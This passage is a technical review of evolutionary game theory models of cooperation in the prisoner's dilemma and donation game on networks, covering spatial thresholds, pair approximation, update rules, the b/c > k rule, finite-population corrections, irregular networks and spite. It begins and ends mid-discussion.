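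Some spatial models do have a sudden transition. Das Bairagya, Newton and Chakraborty (2026), in *Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma*, placed 100 players on a ring with two neighbours each. Either one player picks its best reply, or two neighbours switch together if neither loses and at least one gains. Players do not imitate one another. When two neighbouring defectors both start cooperating, each loses 2c by helping two neighbours and gains b from the other. Both therefore benefit if b > 2c, which is r < 1. Below r = 1, cooperation persists as long as players sometimes act in pairs, however rarely. At r = 1 it drops abruptly to zero, unless players always act in pairs.

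### Random networks and the pair approximation

Hauert and Szabó found that cooperators did better on a random regular network than on the lattice, and survived over a wider range of r. In their random network, each player had four neighbours drawn at random from the whole population. This result is unexpected if clusters keep cooperators alive, because breaking up the lattice should then hurt them. When the researchers rewired only 3% of the lattice's links, the result fell between the two.

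Short loops are one possible explanation. On a square lattice, two members of a cluster of cooperators often share a neighbour outside it, as they do beside the player who sticks out from a border, and a defector in that position collects from both. A large random regular network has very few short loops, so the network around any player looks like a tree. On a tree, a defector next to a connected cluster touches only one of its members, because touching two would close a loop. Unless it also borders a second cluster, the defector earns 1 + r, which is less than any cooperator in the cluster with two or more cooperating neighbours earns.

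On random regular and small-world networks, the fraction of cooperators instead falls to zero linearly, with an exponent of 1. Random long-range links destroy the spatial correlations that produce the exponent of 0.57 on the lattice.

Random networks do not help cooperators under every rule. Segovia-Martin used Nowak and May's game and copying rule to compare the eight-neighbour grid with a random regular network with eight neighbours per player. The random network had 19% cooperators at T = 1.45 and about 0.1% from T = 1.55 onwards, while the grid still had 43% at T = 1.60. When players always copy the best performer, solid blocks of cooperators are nearly indestructible, but a network without short loops has no solid blocks. Cooperators on the random network survived mostly as stars, each with a central player whose eight neighbours all cooperated, and these seldom formed by chance.

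Hauert and Szabó also tried to calculate the threshold without simulation, using a method called pair approximation. A well-mixed model tracks only the fraction of cooperators. Pair approximation tracks the fractions of neighbouring pairs in which both cooperate, both defect or one does each. To find how fast these fractions change, it takes a neighbouring cooperator and defector and considers all 64 combinations of strategies among their six other neighbours. It estimates how common each combination is from the pair fractions alone. For a chain of three players with strategies s, s′ and s″, for example, the estimate is

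p(s, s′, s″) = p(s, s′) p(s′, s″) / p(s′).

The chance that the third player cooperates thus depends on the middle player but not on the first.

This method predicts that cooperators die out at r = 0.290, or b/c = 4.4, which is almost fourteen times the simulated r_c. Its main error is ignoring loops. On a square lattice, some of the pair's six other neighbours are neighbours of one another, so their strategies are correlated, but the formula treats them as if they were connected only through the central pair. The method also ignores long-range correlations, which grow near the threshold, and poorly describes the small clusters in which the last cooperators survive there. Since it uses only the number of neighbours, it gives the same answer for the lattice, the small-world network and the random regular network. The linear decline it predicts matches the shape found on random networks, but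 its predicted threshold is too high there as well.

### A tenfold higher estimate

In the same year, Doebeli and Hauert published lattice simulations in which cooperators survived at much larger values of r. They averaged each player's payoffs over its neighbours instead of summing them, and they used a copying rule that reproduces the replicator equation in a well-mixed population. Cooperators formed compact clusters both when all players updated at once and when one player updated at a time. Doebeli and Hauert stress that the range of payoffs that allows cooperation depends on the update rule.

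They explain the result with an argument based on kinship. When cooperators are rare, pair approximation implies that each has on average about one cooperating neighbour. With four neighbours, a cooperator's payoff is therefore b − 4c, while a typical defector has only defecting neighbours and gets nothing. Cooperators should then increase if b > 4c. This resembles Hamilton's rule with a relatedness of 1/4, as well as the general rule that b/c must exceed the number of neighbours.

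This limit is r = 1/3, but the paper gives it as 0.2 and reports that the simulations roughly confirm it. If cooperators in the simulations died out near r = 0.2, the rule overestimates how high r can go before they die out. One reason may be that it compares cooperators with the typical defector, whereas the defectors who compete with them for sites are their neighbors and receive their help. Doebeli and Hauert note that cooperators also compete with one another for sites, which limits their spread.

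Even with this correction, the two 2005 estimates of r_c differ about tenfold, at 0.2 and 0.021. Noise and the treatment of payoffs can change r_c substantially on the same lattice, so neither estimate depends on the lattice alone.

### Adding a third option

Hauert and Szabó added a third strategy to cooperation and defection. A loner opts out of the game, which gives both players a fixed payoff of 0.3. Defectors exploit cooperators, loners do better than defectors who meet only each other, and cooperators do better than loners. Each strategy can therefore invade one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors.

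On the square lattice, this cycle kept cooperators alive at every r. At r = 0.4, almost twenty times the usual threshold, the population settled at 27% cooperators, 23% defectors and 50% loners. Below r = 0.016, loners died out, leaving only cooperators and defectors. On the random regular network, the frequencies of the three strategies oscillated more widely as r rose. Above r = 0.263, the oscillations became so large that one strategy died out and then a second, usually leaving only loners. Pair approximation predicted these oscillations well, though it had failed for the game without loners.

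Empty sites can have a similar effect. In *Three-state coevolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedback*, players die and leave empty sites, a better environment lowers the death rate, and cooperators improve the environment while defectors degrade it. The paper defines r as c/b, so the r values in parentheses are converted to the definition used here. At c/b = 0.2 (r = 0.25), clusters of cooperators maintained a large population in a good environment over a wide range of conditions. At c/b = 0.3 (r = 0.43), they did so mainly when the environment changed slowly, and at c/b = 0.4 (r = 0.67), they did so under none of the conditions tested. These values show where a large population gives way to a sparse one, not where cooperators die out.

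### Signals and a cost of thinking

Another group of models keeps Hauert and Szabó's four neighbours, summed payoffs, copying rule and noise, but adds communication. Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, let each player send a free, non-binding signal of cooperative intent before the donation game. They included four strategies:

- Unconditional cooperators signal and cooperate.
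- Unconditional defectors stay silent and defect.
- Conditional cooperators signal, but cooperate only with players who also signal.
- Strategic defectors signal and then defect.

Conditional cooperators and strategic defectors pay a reasoning cost γ in each game, measured in units of the payoff for mutual cooperation.

When γ = 0, cooperation survived only up to about r = 0.02, as it does without signals. Strategic defectors always signal, so conditional cooperators always help them, and the two play an ordinary donation game. When γ is positive, strategic defectors bear a reasoning cost that unconditional defectors avoid, so unconditional defectors displace them. Clusters of conditional cooperators can then displace the unconditional defectors, who don't signal and so receive no help from them. At r = 0.2, this cycle kept cooperators alive until γ reached about 0.26. Above that, the reasoning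 cost was too high for conditional cooperators to persist, and unconditional defectors took over.

The four strategies are half of the eight possible ones, since a player can signal or not, and has two possible responses to a signal and two to silence. Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026) simulated all eight on a lattice of 40,000 players in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*. High cooperation extended to about r = 0.3 (b/c = 4.3) for reasoning costs of up to 0.25. With the original four strategies, it faded quickly above r = 0.15.

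At r = 0.02, much of the difference came from players who stay silent and cooperate only with others who stay silent. They exploit unconditional cooperators, who signal. Unconditional defectors exploit these silent players, and conditional cooperators displace the defectors. Unconditional cooperators then displace the conditional ones because they have no reasoning cost. This cycle continues across the lattice, and no strategy takes over.

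However, cooperation does not always rise as r and γ fall. At r = 0.2, it dipped when γ was between about 0.08 and 0.2, because strategic defectors did well. When γ was so high that only unconditional strategies survived, cooperators persisted at r = 0.02 but collapsed at r = 0.2. This is expected from clustering alone, since only r = 0.02 is below Hauert and Szabó's threshold.

### Random exploration

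These models allow almost no spontaneous change of strategy. In the 2026 study of exploration, Song and colleagues varied how often a player picks one of the eight strategies at random instead of copying a neighbour. Averaged over values of r and γ between 0 and 0.3, cooperation peaked when players chose at random about once in every 1,000 updates. The peak occurred at about the same rate on lattices, small-world networks and random networks.

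The rate affects how the population cycles among defectors, conditional cooperators, unconditional cooperators and silent players who cooperate only with other silent players. At a rate of 0.00001, a population of only defectors stays that way for most of the run. At 0.0001, a conditional cooperator occasionally appears and sets off a large wave of cooperation, but defectors dominate for long periods between waves. At 0.01 and above, new strategies appear everywhere at once and break up clusters before they can grow. A rate of 0.001 keeps the gaps between waves short without destroying the clusters.

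Some of this gain may come from the small size of the simulations, which used 2,500 players, compared with 160,000 to a million in Hauert and Szabó's. Without exploration, most runs ended in full cooperation or full defection. Small populations lose strategies by chance more often than large ones, and random switching reintroduces them. Random switching also removes the sharp threshold, because cooperators keep reappearing at any r.

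Exploration did not sustain cooperation when the dilemma was strong or the cost of reasoning was high. At γ = 0.3, conditional strategies died out, leaving only unconditional cooperators and defectors. On scale-free networks, where a few players have very many neighbours, almost all players cooperated without exploration, and random switching only reduced cooperation.

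## Why must the benefit exceed the cost times the number of neighbours?

Hauert and Szabó's threshold of 0.0211 belongs to one lattice, one copying rule and one level of noise. Under weak selection there is a much more general result. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, considered large networks on which every player has k neighbours. They found that death-birth updating favours cooperation when

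b/c > k, or equivalently r < 1/(k − 1).

When the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the number of neighbours, a single cooperator in a random position has more than a 1/N chance of taking over a population of N, and a single defector among cooperators has less than a 1/N chance. With four neighbours, the benefit must be more than four times the cost (r < 1/3), and with ten, more than ten times the cost (r < 1/9). Players sum their payoffs over all their neighbours, and the parameter w sets the strength of selection.

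### The rule on a ring

On a ring, where k = 2, simple arithmetic gives the answer. The descendants of a single cooperator always form one unbroken block, so the block can only grow or shrink at its two ends. These are the payoffs near one end:

| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator inside the block | 2 | 2b − 2c |
| Last cooperator | 1 | b − 2c |
| First defector | 1 | b |
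| Next defector | 0 | 0 |

Under death-birth updating, the end of the block can move when the first defector or the last cooperator dies. If the first defector dies, the last cooperator, with payoff b − 2c, competes for the site with the next defector, whose payoff is 0. If the last cooperator dies, the cooperator inside the block, with payoff 2b − 2c, competes with the first defector, whose payoff is b. In both cases the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is b − 2c, so the block tends to grow if b > 2c.

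Under birth-death updating, the end of the block moves only when the last cooperator or the first defector reproduces into the other's site. The cooperator earns b − 2c and the defector earns b. The cooperator therefore earns 2c less, however large b is, and the block tends to shrink.

Under imitation updating, a player also includes its own payoff in the comparison. When the first defector reconsiders, it compares its own payoff of b with the last cooperator's b − 2c and the next defector's 0. The cooperator's payoff exceeds the average of the three by (b − 4c)/3. When the last cooperator reconsiders, the defector's payoff falls short of the average for the last cooperator and its two neighbours by the same amount. Imitation therefore favours cooperation only if b > 4c.

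### One extra cooperating neighbour

When k is 3 or more, a cooperator's descendants break up into clusters with too many shapes to follow. Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore used pair approximation, which tracks only the strategies of neighbouring pairs.

Weak selection makes the method manageable because it separates two time scales. Payoffs hardly affect who fills a vacant site, so the overall fraction of cooperators changes slowly, at a rate proportional to w. Each replacement still changes who lives next to whom, and local clustering settles quickly. We can therefore calculate the clustering while ignoring payoffs, and then work out how selection acts on it.

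Let q_C be the chance that a neighbour of a cooperator cooperates, and q_D the chance that a neighbour of a defector does. Two kinds of event change the number of neighbouring pairs in which both players cooperate:

- A defector dies and a cooperating neighbour fills the site. The newcomer's parent is next to it and cooperates. Each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q_D. The population gains 1 + (k − 1)q_D cooperating pairs on average.
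- A cooperator dies and a defecting neighbour fills the site. The newcomer's parent defects, and each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q_C. The population loses (k − 1)q_C cooperating pairs on average.

Without selection these events are equally common, so the number of cooperating pairs is steady when the gain equals the loss:

(k − 1)(q_C − q_D) = 1.

Among k − 1 neighbours, a cooperator thus has on average one more cooperating neighbour than a defector, because offspring start life next to their parent, who has the same strategy. This difference does not depend on how common cooperators are. With k = 4, q_C is 0.40 and q_D is 0.07 when 10% of the population cooperates, and they are 0.67 and 0.33 when 50% does.

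Now suppose that a player has died and that a cooperator and a defector are among the neighbours competing for its site. Both of them played the dead player, who either helped both or helped neither, so that game cancels out. Among its k − 1 other neighbours the cooperator has one more cooperator, which is worth b. It also pays c to each of its k neighbours. The cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is therefore

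b − kc,

which is positive when b/c > k.

With k = 4 and c = 1, the cooperator is ahead by 1 at b = 5 and behind by 1 at b = 3. Under weak selection, a lead of 1 has a tiny effect on any one replacement. If two cooperators and two defectors compete at w = 0.01, it raises the chance that a cooperator wins from 0.5 to about 0.5025.

Selection can oppose cooperation even when cooperators earn more than defectors on average. Across the whole population, a cooperator has on average k/(k − 1) more cooperating neighbours than a defector has, so cooperators earn more once b/c exceeds k − 1. With k = 4 and b/c = 3.5, cooperators earn more on average, but selection still opposes cooperation. A cooperator's advantage over the defectors it competes with is smaller than this average advantage, because competitors for a site share a neighbour and get the same help from it.

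### The chance of taking over

With the clustering fixed, the fraction of cooperators x changes in proportion to (b − kc)x(1 − x). This is the equation for a well-mixed population with −c replaced by a multiple of b − kc. Cooperators therefore tend to increase at every frequency or decline at every frequency, with no stable mixture like the one on Hauert and Szabó's lattice. Adding the effect of chance gives the fixation probability, which in the donation game simplifies to

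ρ_C ≈ 1/N + w(b − kc)(N − 1)/(2N).

For N = 100, k = 4, c = 1 and w = 0.001, the probability that a single cooperator's strategy takes over the population is 0.0105 at b = 5, 0.0100 at b = 4 and 0.0095 at b = 3.

Earlier work by van Baalen and Rand implied a different condition, b/c > k²/(k − 1), which means b/c must exceed about 5.3 when each individual has four neighbours. Their model included empty sites, and their condition concerned only whether a few cooperators begin to increase. Fixation also requires cooperators to keep spreading until no defectors remain.

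### Other update rules

Under birth-death updating, a cooperator's payoff must be compared with that of a neighbouring defector. On average, the cooperator still has one more cooperator among its k − 1 other neighbours than the defector has among its own. But the defector also has the cooperator as a neighbour, so both get the same amount of help and only the cooperator bears the cost. The difference is −kc, which is negative whatever the benefit. On Hauert and Szabó's lattice, too, a cooperator needed one extra cooperating neighbour just to match the defector beside it. Under weak selection it has exactly one extra on average, so the cost leaves it with the lower payoff.

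Ohtsuki and Nowak show in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* that pairwise comparison behaves like birth-death updating when selection is weak, because neighbours compete directly under both rules. Cooperators survived under pairwise comparison in Hauert and Szabó's simulations, but those used κ = 0.1, which is far from weak selection.

Imitation combines both comparisons. A cooperator competes with players two steps away to be copied by a neighbour they share. It also competes directly with its neighbours, in two ways: a neighbour weighs the cooperator's payoff against its own, and the cooperator weighs its neighbours' payoffs against its own. Allen and Nowak (2014), in *Games on graphs*, work out that comparisons two steps away have weight k and direct comparisons have weight 2. The total is

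k(b − kc) + 2(−kc) = k[b − (k + 2)c],

so selection favours cooperation when b/c > k + 2. On the ring this is the 4 that the arithmetic above produced.

A population can also mix the two rules, using death-birth updating with probability δ at each step and birth-death updating otherwise. For this case, Brewster and colleagues cite a result of Zukewich and others that gives the condition b/c > k/δ. Averaging the payoff differences of the two rules gives δb − kc, which matches this condition. If the two kinds of step are equally likely and k = 4, the benefit must exceed eight times the cost.

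| Update rule | Cooperation favoured if | In terms of r | With k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | b/c > k | r < 1/(k − 1) | r < 0.333 |
| Imitation | b/c > k + 2 | r < 1/(k + 1) | r < 0.2 |
| Half death-birth, half birth-death | b/c > 2k | r < 1/(2k − 1) | r < 0.143 |
| Birth-death | never | none | none |
| Pairwise comparison | never | none | none |

Allen and Nowak also consider versions in which payoff affects who dies instead of who reproduces. Birth-death updating then has the threshold k, and death-birth updating never favours cooperation, so the order of birth and death alone does not determine whether cooperation can succeed. In all four versions, cooperation can succeed only if payoff affects the second choice, which is made among the neighbours of the player first chosen from the whole population.

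### Partners and competitors

The usual explanation is that cooperation fails when players compete with the same neighbours they help. Taylor, Day and Wild (2007), in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, consider a player i who helps a player j, so that j has more offspring. Under birth-death updating, those offspring replace j's neighbours, including i. Part of the harm therefore falls on i, and j's neighbours as a group are more closely related to i than j is. Under death-birth updating, j's offspring fill sites next to j, and the losers are the other players who were competing for those sites. These players live two steps from j and are no more closely related to i than j is, so selection can favour helping.

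The scale of competition does matter, but Allen and Nowak consider this explanation incomplete. They analyse populations with two networks, one for playing the game and another for reproduction, so that partners and competitors can be different players. Birth-death updating still never favours cooperation, and they attribute this to the fact that a cooperator cannot be its own partner. Its competitors' partners are therefore slightly more likely to cooperate than its own partners are, so on average its competitors receive more help than it does. Under death-birth updating, the cooperator competes with players two steps away, whose partners are less likely to cooperate than the cooperator's own.

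### Simulations of the rule

Ohtsuki and colleagues tested b/c > k on five kinds of network: rings, lattices, random regular networks, random networks with varying numbers of neighbours, and scale-free networks. On rings with k above 2, players also interacted with more distant players on both sides. The populations had 100 or 500 players, and average k ranged from 2 to 10. Each run began with one randomly placed cooperator and ended when all players had the same strategy. The researchers used w = 0.01 and estimated each fixation probability from a million runs, enough to measure a probability near 0.01 to within about 0.0001.

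The fixation probability crossed 1/N close to b/c = k, but usually slightly above it. Ohtsuki and colleagues conclude that b/c > k is necessary but not sufficient in a finite population. The gap was smaller with 500 players than with 100, and largest on random and scale-free networks with an average of ten neighbours. Scale-free networks fitted somewhat less well than random ones, probably because their players differ more in how many neighbours they have. The derivation assumes that everyone has k neighbours, so irregular networks need a separate calculation. Under imitation updating, the results agreed similarly well with a threshold of k + 2 on all five kinds of network with 100 players.

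Under weak selection, loops in a lattice do not affect the threshold, although some error was expected on lattices too because pair approximation ignores loops.

### The exact threshold in a finite population

Taylor, Day and Wild derived an exact condition for networks so symmetric that any two players could swap places without changing the pattern of links. Rings, square lattices with opposite edges joined, and many other regular networks have this property. Death-birth updating under weak selection favours cooperation on them if

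b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

Chen (2011) then proved in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* that the condition holds on every connected regular network, symmetric or not. He called the 2006 argument "clever, but nonrigorous". His proof treats the game as a small disturbance of a model in which players copy random neighbours.

Allen and Nowak's proof for symmetric networks is short enough to follow here. Start from a cooperator and take n random steps along the network. Let s_n be the chance that the player at the end cooperates, when payoffs have no effect and players occasionally mutate. Two different players usually share a strategy because the parent of the younger one shared it with the older one. That parent lived one step further away, so s_n and s_(n+1) are almost equal. The small drop from one to the next is proportional to Np_n − 1, where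 p_n is the chance that n steps lead back to the start. No steps always do (p_0 = 1), one step never does (p_1 = 0), and two steps do so with probability 1/k. The successive drops are therefore in the proportions

- s_0 − s_1: N − 1
- s_1 − s_2: −1
- s_2 − s_3: N/k − 1.

A player n steps away earns bs_(n+1) − cs_n per neighbour on average. Death-birth updating favours cooperation if the cooperator earns more than players two steps away, which means b(s_1 − s_3) > c(s_0 − s_2). Adding up the drops gives

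b(N/k − 2) > c(N − 2),

which is Taylor, Day and Wild's condition. Triangles and longer loops would change p_3, p_4 and so on, but none of these appears. Two regular networks with the same N and k have the same threshold, even if one is a lattice and the other is random.

Birth-death updating and pairwise comparison compare the cooperator with players one step away. The condition becomes b(s_1 − s_2) > c(s_0 − s_1), or −b > c(N − 1), which is the condition for a well-mixed population. Under these rules, the network makes no difference to whether selection favours cooperation. Imitation gives

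b/c > [N(k + 2) − 2k − 2]/(N − 2k − 2),

which Chen also proved for every regular network.

In a population of 100 with four neighbours each, death-birth updating requires b/c > 98/23 = 4.26, so r must be below 0.307 instead of 0.333. Imitation requires b/c > 6.56, or r < 0.18 instead of 0.2. The correction grows quickly with the number of neighbours, as the death-birth thresholds for 100 players show:

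| Neighbours (k) | Large population: b/c | 100 players: b/c | 100 players: r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.04 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.26 | 0.307 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.25 | 0.089 |
| 25 | 25 | 49 | 0.021 |
| 40 | 40 | 196 | 0.005 |
| 49 | 49 | 2,401 | 0.0004 |
| 50 or more | 50 or more | none | none |

Population size accounts for much of the gap in the 2006 simulations. At k = 10, the exact threshold is 12.25 with 100 players and 10.4 with 500.

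Once k reaches N/2, N/k − 2 is zero or negative, and no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. Two players who each have half the population as neighbours share so many of them that a cooperator helps its competitors almost as much as its own cluster. Complete bipartite networks with two groups of equal size have k = N/2, and their b* is infinite. At k = N − 1 everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, and the formula gives 1 − N, the negative value for a well-mixed population.

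In small populations, the threshold for cooperation can be much higher than the simple rule predicts. On the Petersen graph, where ten players have three neighbours each, cooperation requires b/c > 6 rather than b/c > 3. In two connected rings of 18 players each, again with three neighbours per player, the threshold is 3.4. Taylor, Day and Wild checked the formula by simulating networks of 6 to 20 players with k = 3, with 10,000 runs for each population size and value of b/c. The formula correctly predicted when cooperators would spread, even though the cost was a tenth of baseline fitness, which is not especially weak selection.

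Players may also interact more with some neighbours than with others. Allen and Nowak replace k with an effective number of neighbours, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each neighbour's share of a player's interactions. A player who has ten neighbours, but devotes half its interactions to one and splits the rest equally among the other nine, has an effective number of 3.6. In a large population where everyone divides interactions this way, and ties have the same relative strengths for reproduction as for interaction, cooperation needs b/c > 3.6 instead of b/c > 10. Ohtsuki and colleagues had suggested that a few strong ties could make the rule easier to satisfy in human networks. They also proposed testing the rule by having people play on networks with different numbers of neighbours.

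### Where the first cooperators stand

Chen showed that the threshold for b/c stays the same if the process begins with several cooperators in random positions instead of one. With n cooperators, selection favours cooperation if their chance of taking over exceeds the neutral value, n/N.

Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs*, went further and found the threshold for any particular arrangement. Let x be the fraction of cooperators at the start. Let m_1 be the chance that a randomly chosen player cooperates while a player one random step away defects, and m_2 the same chance for a player two random steps away. Under death-birth updating, the critical ratio is

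(b/c)* = k[Nx(1 − x) − m_1] / [Nx(1 − x) − k(m_1 + m_2)],

provided the denominator is positive. Otherwise no benefit is large enough. For one cooperator, the formula reduces to Taylor, Day and Wild's condition.

Placing two cooperators side by side lowers the threshold whenever N > 2k, because each starts with a cooperating neighbour. Placing them at least three steps apart raises it. On a square lattice with 100 players, the effect is slight. The critical ratio is 4.26 for one cooperator, 4.23 for two adjacent ones and 4.264 for two that are far apart. The differences are much larger on the Frucht graph, which has 12 players with three neighbours each.

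| Starting cooperators on the Frucht graph | Critical b/c | r |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 0.25 |
| Two adjacent, no shared neighbour | 4.67 | 0.27 |
| Two at least three steps apart | 5.4 | 0.23 |
| Three, all at least three steps apart | 6 | 0.2 |

Three cooperators placed far apart form the least favourable arrangement on this network. Swapping all cooperators and defectors gives an equally unfavourable one, because the swap never changes the critical ratio.

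Starting with several cooperators instead of one can even create or remove the threshold. On a network of nine players with four neighbours each, a single cooperator has a critical ratio of 28 (r = 0.037), but Chen and colleagues found an arrangement of several cooperators for which no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. On another small network, a single cooperator can never be favoured, but one arrangement of several has a critical ratio of 42 (r = 0.024). Under birth-death updating, selection opposes cooperation from every starting arrangement.

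For a fixed k, all these thresholds approach k as the population grows, so where cooperators start matters mainly in small groups. Calculating the critical ratio of any one arrangement is quick, since the work grows in proportion to N. Finding the best arrangement is harder, because N players have 2^N possible arrangements. Chen and colleagues left open whether there is a fast method for finding the best one.

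## How is the threshold found for an irregular network?

The rule b/c > k assumes that every player has k neighbours. On an irregular network, some players have many more neighbours than others, so Ohtsuki and colleagues replaced k with the average number of neighbours, ⟨k⟩, in their simulations. Konno (2010) argued in *A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks* that ⟨k⟩ averages over the wrong players.

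### The neighbours of a vacant site

When a player dies under death-birth updating, its neighbours compete for the site, and players with many links are neighbours of many others. Suppose that half the players have two neighbours and half have six. The average is four, but three-quarters of all link ends belong to players with six, so a randomly chosen neighbour has five neighbours on average. If players' numbers of neighbours are unrelated to those of the players they are linked to, the average for a neighbour is

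⟨k_nn⟩ = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ = ⟨k⟩ + σ²/⟨k⟩,

where σ² is the variance in the number of neighbours.

Konno repeated the pair approximation behind b/c > k, but gave every competitor ⟨k_nn⟩ neighbours. The rest of the argument is unchanged, so selection favours cooperation when

b/c > ⟨k_nn⟩, or r < 1/(⟨k_nn⟩ − 1).

In the example above, r* falls from 1/3 to 1/4. With an average of ten neighbours, the threshold is b/c = 10 (r* = 0.111) on a regular network and 11 (r* = 0.1) on a random one, where the variance in the number of neighbours equals the mean. On a typical scale-free network this variance grows with population size, so an infinite network has no threshold, although a small one can have one.

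In Konno's simulations of 600 to 700 players, the fixation probability crossed 1/N close to ⟨k_nn⟩ on both random and scale-free networks. But the scale-free networks had an exponent of 7.5, at which large hubs are rare. Typical exponents lie between 2 and 3. The simulations therefore did not test the prediction on networks dominated by hubs, where other studies, using different rules, had found that cooperators do well.

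No formula based only on players' numbers of neighbours can be exact for every network. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) calculated the threshold for every connected network of six players. Some networks with the same list of neighbour counts, such as 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, had different thresholds.

### Tracing strategies back to a common ancestor

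Allen and colleagues' method works for any network under weak selection. It traces each player's strategy backwards in time, through the chain of neighbours it was inherited from. When payoffs have no effect, each neighbour is equally likely to have been the parent, so the line of ancestors is a random walk on the network. The lines of two players eventually meet at a common ancestor, which is called coalescence. Players whose lines meet quickly are likely to have the same strategy, because there has been little time for either to change.

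Let τ_ij be the expected time for the lines of players i and j to meet when, at each step, one of the two lines moves to a random neighbour. If i and j are the same player, τ_ij is zero. Otherwise

τ_ij = 1 + ½ Σ_k (p_ik τ_jk + p_jk τ_ik),

where p_ik is the chance that a step from i leads to k. There is one such equation for each pair of players, or 4,950 for a population of 100, and a computer can solve them quickly. Allen and colleagues proved that τ_ij is also the expected time for which i and j have different strategies, counted from the appearance of a single cooperator until one strategy takes over.

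Now let t_n be the average of τ_ij over the two ends of an n-step random walk, whose starting player is chosen with a chance proportional to its number of links. Suppose that T is the expected time until one strategy takes over. A cooperator pays c throughout T, and a neighbour helps it for a time T − t_1. Its competitors, two steps away, cooperate for T − t_2 and receive help, from players three steps from the cooperator, for T − t_3. The cooperator does better than its competitors if

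−cT + b(T − t_1) > −c(T − t_2) + b(T − t_3).

T cancels, which leaves b(t_3 − t_1) > ct_2. If t_3 exceeds t_1, the threshold is

(b/c)* = t_2/(t_3 − t_1), or r* = (t_3 − t_1)/(t_1 + t_2 − t_3).

Players here average their payoffs over their neighbours. Allen and colleagues also give a formula for summed payoffs. The result is exact only in the limit of weak selection. In simulations of 100 players on four kinds of irregular network, it remained accurate when cooperating lowered a player's fitness by 2.5% of its baseline. For arbitrarily strong selection, no fast general method exists unless P = NP.

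### Three small networks

Suppose four players, A, B, C and D, form a row. Half the time, A's line of ancestors moves first, and it can only go to B, so it meets B's line. Otherwise B's line moves first, with equal probability to A, where the two meet, or to C. So τ_AB = 1 + τ_AC/4. Solving this together with the equations for the other pairs gives τ_AB = 15/7, τ_BC = 23/7, τ_AC = 32/7 and τ_AD = 39/7. The averages are t_1 = 53/21, t_2 = 32/21 and t_3 = 61/21, so the threshold is 32/(61 − 53) = 4.

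| Network | t_1 | t_2 | t_3 | (b/c)* | r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four players in a line | 2.52 | 1.52 | 2.90 | 4 | 1/3 |
| Three players in a line | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 | infinite | 0 |
| Three players, all linked | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −2 | −1/3 |

Three players in a line form the smallest star, a network with one hub and any number of leaves. Every walk on a star alternates between the hub and a leaf, so it reaches the same kind of site after one step as after three, and t_1 = t_3. No benefit is large enough to favor cooperation. When a leaf dies, the hub fills the site whatever it earned. When the hub dies, the leaves compete to replace it. The hub was their only partner, so they all received the same help, but the cooperators among them also paid c.

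Linking the hubs of two stars changes the result. With n leaves on each star, Allen and colleagues obtain

(b/c)* = (n + 1)²(10n² + 17n + 5) / [n(4n³ + 12n² + 11n + 5)].

This is 4 for n = 1, the line of four players, and 2.85 for n = 5. It approaches 5/2 (r* = 2/3) as n grows. Suppose one star has become all cooperators and the other all defectors. If the defecting hub dies, its leaves, who earn nothing, compete with the cooperating hub, who earns almost b − c. If the cooperating hub dies, its leaves, who earn b − c, compete with the defecting hub, who earns only b/(n + 1). The cooperators earn more in both cases if b/c > (n + 1)/n. The overall threshold is higher because cooperators gain less while a star is still mixed.

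Linking the hubs of many large stars to one another lowers the threshold to 3/2 (r* = 2), below the average of two neighbours per player. Thresholds below the average number of neighbours seem to be rare. Allen and colleagues computed thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players, and every positive threshold was above the average. ⟨k_nn⟩ was a reasonable estimate of the threshold for many of these networks, but networks with the same ⟨k_nn⟩ often had quite different thresholds. It is a very poor estimate for the two joined stars, where it is about n/2 and so grows without limit. Their hubs are linked almost entirely to leaves, which violates Konno's assumption that the numbers of neighbours of linked players are unrelated.

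### Negative thresholds and spite

About 29% of the random networks had no positive threshold. When t_3 is less than t_1, the threshold is negative, so selection doesn't favour cooperation in any donation game. It instead favours spite, where b is negative, if b/c < (b/c)*.

Three players who are all linked show why. When one dies, the other two compete for its site. Suppose one of them cooperates and the other defects. Their games with the dead player cancel out again, but they also played each other. Payoffs are averaged over two neighbours, so the cooperator paid c and gave its only competitor b/2. Its payoff minus the competitor's is −c − b/2, which is positive only if b < −2c. An act that costs the actor 1 must therefore harm each neighbour by more than 2 to be favoured. In a well-mixed population of 100, where the threshold is −99, the harm must exceed 99 because it is spread over many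 players who are not competing for the same site at that moment.

A negative r* means that selection favours helping only if the helper itself gains. For three linked players, r* is −1/3, so the helper must gain at least half of what it gives the other player. The ratio r does not suit spite, because b − c is then negative and dividing the payoffs by it would reverse their order.

Selection can favor spite on a small network and cooperation on a larger one of the same kind. One example is Allen and colleagues' "ceiling fan," a star whose n leaves are also linked in pairs. Its threshold, 4(6n − 7)/(3n − 16), changes from negative to positive as n grows.

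| Leaves (n) | (b/c)* | r* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −0.333 |
| 4 | −17 | −0.056 |
| 6 | 58 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 15.1 | 0.071 |
| very many | 8 | 0.143 |

### Strong ties and effective degree

Cooperation does best when players have strong ties to particular partners. Allen and colleagues measure this by the chance that a player's neighbour, picked with probability proportional to tie strength, would pick that player back by the same rule. On large networks where no player has a sizeable share of all ties, the threshold for b/c is 1 divided by a weighted average of these chances. If each player has k equal ties, the chance is 1/k, so the threshold is k, which matches the rule b/c > k.

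A strong tie can even rescue cooperation when everyone interacts with everyone else. Suppose that each of N players has one partner with a tie of strength w, and ties of strength 1 to all the others. The threshold is

(b/c)* = (N + w − 2)²/[(w − 2)² − N],

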